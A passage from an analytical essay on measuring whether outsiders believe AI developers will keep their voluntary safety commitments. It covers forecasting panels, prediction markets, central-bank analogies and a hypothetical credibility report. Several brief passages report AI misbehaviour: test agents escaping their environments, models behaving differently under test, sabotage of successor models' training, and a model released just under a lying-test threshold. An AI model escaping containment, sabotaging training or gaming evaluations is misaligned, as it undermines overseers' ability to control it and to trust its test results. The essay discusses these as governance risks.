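A developer can't assume this, because belief in its safety promise could affect its conduct in two opposite ways. Treating the forecasters' figures as the true chances shows how.

People who believe a developer's safety commitment may put less pressure on the developer to keep it. Legislators who trust Developer A might drop a plan for inspections, journalists might ask fewer questions, and employees might stop checking whether managers were preparing for the threshold. If this trust reduced the chance of honouring a promise in force from 0.7 to 0.55, the chance of compliance would fall from 0.56 to 0.44 (0.8 × 0.55), which would help make the trust unjustified. Some LEAP forecasters expected voluntary restraint to make government restrictions unnecessary.

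Belief could also encourage rivals to match the promise, because a competitor that expects Developer A to hold back has less to fear from holding back itself. If rivals did so, none would be ahead when the trigger occurred, and in the forecasters' scenarios the chance of compliance is 0.68 when the leading rival is level. Belief would then have made the promise easier to keep, as it does in central banking. But a less scrupulous rival might see Developer A's restraint as a chance to pull ahead. If that rival gained a six-month lead, the chance of compliance would again be 0.44.

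There is some evidence that promises spread from one company to another. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and they worry that those companies will use Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own. Neither point shows that companies respond to a rival's commitment because they believe it, since a company might copy a rival's policy to please regulators without expecting the rival to follow it.

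Developers may also try to keep up the outside pressure themselves. In his November essay, Amodei listed Anthropic's voluntary steps as moves towards principles he was proposing for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's summary, these principles include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators with access like an employee's. Trust in Anthropic will reduce the demand for a law if legislators treat the voluntary steps as a substitute for one, but it need not if they treat the steps as a sample of what a law could require.

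A panel can estimate how legislators and rivals would react to greater trust in Developer A, but it can't determine which reaction would have the larger effect. A rise in the developer's credibility therefore isn't necessarily good for safety.

### Who has money at stake

In April 2016 the franc was the seventh most traded currency in the world. Exporters, banks and pension funds stood to lose money if they misjudged the floor, so their views affected the market whether or not anyone surveyed them. In Denmark, Rohde said, nearly two-thirds of the extra demand for kroner in early 2015 came from domestic investors, including pension funds and insurers, some of whom were protecting themselves against a break in the peg.

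If Developer A kept a safety promise, few people would directly gain or lose money. A customer might get a model later than planned, and a competitor might win some business. The people the promise protects from catastrophe have a great deal at stake, but no reason to trade on whether the promise will be kept. This is one reason AI safety contracts are thinly traded.

Large stakes are less of an advantage than they seem. Even with them, researchers produced estimates of 20 and 50 per cent for the same event in the same weeks. Hedging also pushes prices away from beliefs, although Funke and colleagues found this effect negligible for the franc. A small panel with a good scoring rule might produce a more useful figure than a heavily traded market whose prices are hard to interpret.

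Developer A could also create a financial stake in its promise by issuing a bond that paid an extra percentage point of interest in any year when the trigger occurred and the company failed to do what it originally promised. By the forecasters' figures, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22 a year. Investors who agreed would accept about 0.22 points less in ordinary interest than on a similar bond without the clause. Researchers would still need a separate estimate of the trigger's probability, and the company would have to want the scrutiny. A developer that expected to break its promise would have little reason to issue the bond, so researchers would lack the measure where they most needed it.

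### Believed promises and adequate ones

Expectations can be perfectly anchored to a bad target. If a central bank promised 10 per cent inflation and everyone expected 10 per cent, the bank would score perfectly on every measure of credibility. A developer that promised very little would also score perfectly if everyone believed it. Williams and Freund call some of Anthropic's unconditional commitments, such as keeping its existing safeguards in place, relatively modest.

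Credibility measures are still worth using, even though they don't test whether a target is right. Combined with a rating of how ambitious each commitment is, they help clarify the dispute over Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment.

Suppose the old commitment would have cut the risk of a catastrophe by 80 per cent if Anthropic had kept it, and the new ones would cut it by 10 per cent. Suppose also that outsiders correctly put the chance of Anthropic keeping the new ones at 0.95. The new commitments then reduce the risk by 9.5 per cent on average. If the old commitment had a 0.3 chance of being kept, it would have reduced the risk by 24 per cent on average, and dropping it was a serious loss. If the chance was 0.1, the average reduction would have been only 8 per cent. The old and new commitments reduce the risk equally if the chance was about 0.12.

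Williams and Freund's case for an open change is therefore stronger the less credible the old commitment was, but no one measured its credibility while it was in force. The calculation also omits some benefits on each side, such as the Risk Reports and the public alarm that a pause would have caused.

The figures of 80 and 10 per cent are the weak point. Economists disagree about the best inflation target, but they can study how economies have fared at different rates. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes, and well-informed people disagree enormously. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and reads Amodei as believing much less would be enough.

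Amodei also wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", meaning that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely. Someone could be sure that Anthropic would keep this promise and still not be reassured. The promise applies only if the company changes its mind, so it would protect nobody if the company was confident and wrong.

### When the past is a poor guide

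The Danish peg is more than forty years old, and each crisis it survives tells investors something about the next. Developer A's record may go out of date much faster. Suppose forecasters think that evidence about a developer loses half its value each year, because models, rivals and managers change so quickly. Even if the company passed one test every year for ever, its record would never be worth more than

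1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

fresh tests. If evidence about a central bank takes ten years to lose half its value, the same sum comes to about 15.

Central banks have faced new conditions too. Denmark took its main interest rate below zero in 2012, when there was little experience of negative rates anywhere. When the European Central Bank began buying bonds worth 60 to 80 billion euros a month, Denmark could no longer follow its policy just by copying changes in interest rates. The krone's peg to the euro survived, so an institution can keep a promise even after its original methods are no longer enough. An organisation's habits may also change more slowly than its technology. A developer that has repeatedly accepted delays to keep its safety commitments might keep doing so with models very different from today's.

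However, the Danish central bank defended the same kind of promise throughout, while AI developers keep changing what their promises cover. Williams and Freund record that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, and added the risk that a model might sabotage the training of its successors. A company's record on biological weapons may reveal little about how it would handle the risk of sabotage.

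Technical change can also make a developer break a promise it means to keep. Constantin reported that OpenAI's test agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, though the company had deliberately lowered their safeguards. If Developer A promised to withhold a model and the model escaped, the promise would fail even if the company was sincere. Forecasters should estimate this risk separately from the risk that managers change their minds, because past restraint is evidence about the managers but almost no evidence of whether the company could contain a more capable model.

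### Which differences can be repaired

The table ranks the differences from the easiest to repair to the hardest.

| Difference | Best repair | What the repair leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Promises depend on rivals | Better questions: state each rival's position and ask about joint outcomes | Rivals that forecasters know little about |
| Developers rewrite their promises | Better questions: save the text and estimate revision risk separately | Rewrites prompted by the trigger itself |
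| Few people have money at stake | Better questions, with rewards for accuracy | Weak rewards when the trigger is unlikely |
| No regular, independent record | New disclosure, checked by outsiders | Models that behave differently under test |
| Past conduct goes out of date | New disclosure about coming models and containment | Dangers that nobody has foreseen |
| Belief may change conduct either way | None until there are many more cases | Whether more trust makes AI safer |
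| Tests are rare | None | Doubt about how a developer would act under severe pressure |
| A believed promise may be inadequate | None | Disagreement about how much safety is enough |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A developer could start publishing a monthly record of its safety practices next year. Companies will resist disclosure about future models more, because it might help competitors. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions to METR's assessment.

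The problem of rare tests comes above the problem of inadequate promises because it may ease with time. If developers cross several thresholds a year, forecasters will eventually see some developers under real pressure. But even a thousand tested promises would show only how often developers kept them, and people would still have to decide whether the promises were adequate.

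## How a regular credibility report could be built

Nobody seems to publish a regular report on whether outsiders expect AI developers to keep their safety promises. An organiser could build a quarterly one from the methods described so far. The design here is hypothetical, though most of its parts already exist separately.

Suppose the organiser covers five developers and asks about one main promise from each. More promises would give a fuller picture, but forecasters' time is limited. Murphy and colleagues put only five or six questions in each LEAP survey, and the median expert still spent 44 minutes on it.

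### Fixing the promises and their meaning

Each promise the report tracks should require a sacrifice to keep and resemble promises made by other companies. METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, so it is a good place to look for similar promises.

The organiser then copies the exact wording and saves the whole document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is a useful precedent because it took every indicator word for word from the commitments. Old texts are easy to find for some companies. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. When a developer rewrites its promise, the organiser should start a new series and keep asking about the old wording for two more quarters. Statistical offices do much the same when they change the basket of goods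 behind a price index, so that the new basket isn't mistaken for a change in prices.

The organiser also has to name the document each question is about, because a forecaster asked about "Anthropic's framework" could have either of two in mind. Anthropic has a voluntary policy, and just before California's SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Model Republic describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards.

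Even when the text of a commitment has been saved, people can disagree about what it requires. In February 2026 OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating for cybersecurity. Critics said that under the company's Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. xAI had a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, but it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 per cent and said the rule didn't cover coding models.

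A named body should settle such questions in advance. It could have three members, such as a retired judge, a security engineer and a specialist in testing AI models, who serve fixed terms. They would give the developer a chance to object to their reading of each promise, then publish it before the first survey. Later they would decide whether the trigger had occurred, whether a new text was weaker than the old one and whether the developer had kept its promise. They should be free to say that they can't tell.

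### The panel, the questions and the prices

The panel would have three groups of 70 people: AI researchers and policy specialists, people who buy or invest in AI products, and forecasters with strong records. The organiser would publish each group's figures twice, once for all members and once excluding anyone with a tie to the developer in question.

LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83. At those rates, four surveys a year would cost about $117,000. The Social Science Prediction Platform requires its panellists to complete 80 per cent of surveys. With only four surveys a year, the same rule would require panellists to complete all four, so the organiser might hold back part of the fee until the last one.

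Panellists should also be rewarded for accuracy, through a proper scoring rule rather than a prize for the winner. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real competitions reward only the top-ranked forecasters. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* adds that such prizes distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. This matters here because very few questions would be settled in any one year.

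For each promise, panellists would give five probabilities:

- that the trigger occurs within a year
- that the promise is still in force if it does
- that the developer then honours it
- that the developer complies if its leading rival is level
- that it complies if the rival is six months ahead

The organiser should ask forecasters what the developer will do, not what the three-person body will decide. The blogger titotal, who found an error in how LEAP reported one of its questions, recommended asking directly about the event and using separate questions for scoring. The organiser could ask a random tenth of the panel what the body will decide. A large gap between the two sets of answers would mean that forecasters distrusted the body.

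An AI system could supply a cheap daily estimate between surveys. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on a standard set of questions. The report should show the AI estimate separately from the survey results, because the organiser wants to know what people believe. The estimate should also draw on models from several companies, because the developers under examination make many of the models that such systems use.

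The market figures would be monthly average prices for two contracts, one on whether the trigger occurs and one on whether the delay that the promise requires takes place. For announcements, the organiser would measure price changes over one hour, one day and five trading days. It would fix these windows in advance and publish all three results every time, so that nobody could pick the most striking one. It would also list the events that call for an extra survey a week later, such as a new version of a safety policy or a rival's release of a comparable model.

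### A page for Developer A

The page below covers the quarter in which a rival released a comparable model without outside approval. It assumes that Developer A's credibility fell only because forecasters now expect the rival to have a longer lead. The delay contract's price after the release, 24 cents, is a new assumption.

| Developer A | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in compliance, mean | 0.56 | 0.44 |
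| Belief in compliance, median | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement among forecasters | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Chance of the trigger within a year | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Revision risk | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of honouring a promise still in force | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Rival's expected lead | 3 months | 6 months |
| Belief if the rival is level | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Belief if the rival is six months ahead | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Market reading (delay price / trigger price) | 0.56 | 0.48 |
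| Specificity of the promise | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Times the promise has been tested | 0 | 0 |

Experts' belief in Developer A's commitment hasn't changed for a rival's lead of any given size, though a journalist who saw only the first row might write that the developer had lost their trust. Traders seem slightly less worried than the panel, but the difference would disappear if the delay contract were two cents cheaper.

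The median moved further than the mean because the middle forecaster was one of the three who changed their minds. *AIA Forecaster* found that the median of superforecasters' answers was slightly more accurate than the mean, and that the gap was larger for the general public. The median is also less affected by a few people who answer 0 or 1 to make a point. Both the median and the mean would be worth publishing.

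### Why one index would mislead

Reducing the page to a single score could hide differences between companies. Suppose two more companies each have a belief in compliance of 0.56.

| | Developer D | Developer E |
|---|---|---|
| Revision risk | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Chance of honouring a promise still in force | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Belief in compliance | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Belief in compliance if revision risk halves | 0.58 | 0.74 |

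A regulator with only the index would treat Developers D and E alike, even though forecasters doubt them for different reasons. Forecasters expect D to leave its promise unchanged but think it may well break it. They expect E to do whatever its policy requires, but to have changed the policy first. A rule that made revisions harder and halved the risk of them would have almost no effect on belief in D, which needs inspections or penalties instead. The same rule would raise belief in E by 18 or 19 points, provided that E didn't break the promises it could no longer revise.

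An index that also included specificity or past compliance would need weights, and nobody has a good way to choose them. Developers would soon work out which component was easiest to improve.

### How many forecasters and promises it would take

The organiser has to be able to tell a real change in belief from noise. The number of forecasters needed to detect a change of size d in the mean, when the same people answer twice, is roughly

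n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that is really there. The term s is the standard deviation of individual forecasters' changes. It depends on how widely their answers differ, σ, and on the correlation r between their answers in the two rounds:

s² = 2σ²(1 − r).

LEAP gives some idea of σ. On whether AI would help to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2040, the middle half of experts ranged from 30 to 81 per cent. On whether AI progress would be rapid, they ranged from 10 to 30. If the answers followed a bell curve, the standard deviations would be about 0.38 and 0.15. Taking σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, s is also 0.25, and a ten-point change requires

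7.84 × 0.0625 / 0.01 = 49 forecasters.

With r = 0.7, 30 people would be enough. If the organiser recruited new people for each round, it would need 98 every time. If opinions about a promise varied as much as those about the mathematical problem, even a fixed panel with r = 0.5 would need about 113.

Each group starts with 70 people to allow for dropouts. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23 per cent after the first round and 4 per cent after the second. If a group shrank at the same rates, and by another 4 per cent after the third survey, about 50 of the 70 would complete the fourth.

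With five developers and three groups, the report would make 15 comparisons a quarter, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a year. Cutting the rate to 1 per cent would raise the number of forecasters needed from 49 to 73. Smaller panels are much less reliable. The fall from 0.56 to 0.44 came from five people, and a standard test gives a 7 per cent chance that noise alone would produce a shift that large in either direction. Metaculus had five or six people per question at a 2023 workshop on AI policy, and warned readers that the forecasts had only "low to moderate resilience".

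Checking the forecasts against conduct takes far longer. To find out whether a forecast of 0.56 is ten points too high or too low, the organiser would need about

7.84 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.01 = 193

promises whose triggers had occurred. Five promises with a 0.5 chance of being triggered each year would supply 2.5 cases a year, so this would take 77 years. Detecting a ten-point fall in the share of promises kept from one period to the next would take about 388 cases in each period. Both figures assume that the cases are independent.

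Forecasts about whether developers will revise their commitments can be checked sooner than forecasts about whether they will honour them. If forecasters put the risk of revision at 0.2, about 125 clauses would show whether they were off by ten percentage points. Ten clauses a year from each of five policies would supply that many in two and a half years, though it would take longer if one rewrite changes several clauses. The organiser should leave the calibration score for forecasts about honouring promises blank for years and tell readers why.

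### What measurement would do to promises

A developer that expected a public score would have a reason to promise less. Anthropic's thin compliance framework is consistent with this, since regulators could enforce it and its wording is vaguer than that of the company's voluntary document. But this is only one case, and any company's lawyers would be cautious about a text that carries penalties.

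Scoring could also strengthen companies' incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. This incentive already existed under Anthropic's first policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, called the pressure "enormous" but did not think it had led Anthropic to unreasonable decisions. Precise thresholds can also tempt a company to train and test a model until it passes. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released a model that scored 49 per cent on MASK, just under its limit of 50, though this may have been luck.

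A ranking would also put Developer C, which promised an annual safety report, well above Developer A. The organiser can correct for this by asking about the same conduct at every company, whether or not the company has promised it. Suppose forecasters gave a 0.20 chance that Developer C would withhold a dangerous model until an outsider approved the safeguards.

| | Developer A | Developer C |
|---|---|---|
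| Main promise | Withhold a dangerous model until an outsider approves the safeguards | Publish an annual safety report |
| Belief that it will keep its own promise | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Promise to withhold a dangerous model | Yes | None |
| Chance that it would withhold one | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Developer A now looks better on the most important question, and readers can see which promise is missing. A list of standard commitments, with a blank wherever a company has made none, would do the same for the whole industry. The organiser should never count a blank as a kept promise.

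Specificity needs a separate score, or companies could improve their record by being vague. One method gives a point for each of the five parts of a commitment: trigger, action, deadline, judge and amendment clause. Developer A gets four because it has not said who may change its promise or how much notice they must give. A part should earn its point only if two scorers, working separately, could apply it to the same case and agree. Google's framework, for instance, requires new tests after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. A spokesperson at first said that the tests of the older model still applied. A trigger that leaves room for that argument should earn no point.

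Developers also need a way to fix bad promises without looking dishonest. The organiser could record one credit for announcing a revision at least 90 days before it takes effect and before the trigger is close, and another for publishing the reasons beside a comparison of the old and new texts. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length, but its current rules let it publish a change as late as the day the change takes effect. Neither credit should raise the figure for belief in compliance, because explaining a withdrawal well does not restore the promise.

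Even with these remedies, a company could decide that silence was safest. Others would see that it had stayed silent, but that would help only if customers or legislators cared.

### Who could run it

The organiser can't be a developer, a company that sells services to developers or a group that campaigns against them. This excludes many who know the subject best. The Forecasting Research Institute has the most suitable panel, but one of its funders is concerned about AI risk. METR has the archive and the technical knowledge, but it would sometimes have to judge disputes about its own assessments. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks violations of AI safety policies, has already published firm views on several of the companies.

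A university survey centre could run the panel, METR could supply the archived texts, and the three-person body could decide cases under a separate contract. Model Republic argues for a similar split of roles, citing US accounting, where a non-profit board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and companies cannot write their own. For the credibility report, the people who write the questions should not decide the answers, and neither group should choose the panel.

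Open Philanthropy's grant for LEAP was about $536,000 a year, a reasonable first guess at what this report would cost. Several foundations could share the cost, with none paying more than a quarter and each committing for five years so that an unwelcome result couldn't end the project. Insurers and pension funds might subscribe. Developers' money would be acceptable only if all five paid the same amount in advance and none could withdraw it. Many readers would still be suspicious, so it would be simpler to do without that money.

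### Trading by insiders

The organiser also needs rules about who may trade the contracts. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law leaves gaps. Under the main anti-fraud rule, trading while holding confidential information is generally illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. Some exchanges have stricter rules. Levin and colleagues also distinguish trading on secret information from trading on an event that the trader can influence, and a manager at Developer A could do both.

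Employees of technology companies have already been accused of using inside information to bet on prediction markets. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud over Polymarket bets on the company's search rankings, which they said had made $1.2 million (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). The engineer has asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for allegedly using its confidential information on prediction markets.

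Exchanges can punish people too. Kalshi fined a video editor $20,000 and suspended them for two years over about $4,000 of trades on their employer's videos (Fortune, 2026). *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a new rule that will make US exchanges collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, which should make enforcement easier.

The ban should cover staff and directors of the five developers, the outside evaluators, the three judges and the organiser's team. It should also cover panellists, because a panellist who held a contract could profit by skewing a forecast that would move the contract's price when published. For the same reason, the organiser should release the figures at a fixed hour and let as few people as possible see them beforehand.

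An exchange might still refuse to list the contracts. According to Mondaq, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US prediction markets, have warned that contracts are at higher risk of manipulation when their outcome depends on one person or a small group. A contract on whether Developer A's managers will delay a model is one of these. If no exchange will list it, the organiser could leave the market row blank and publish the rest of the page.
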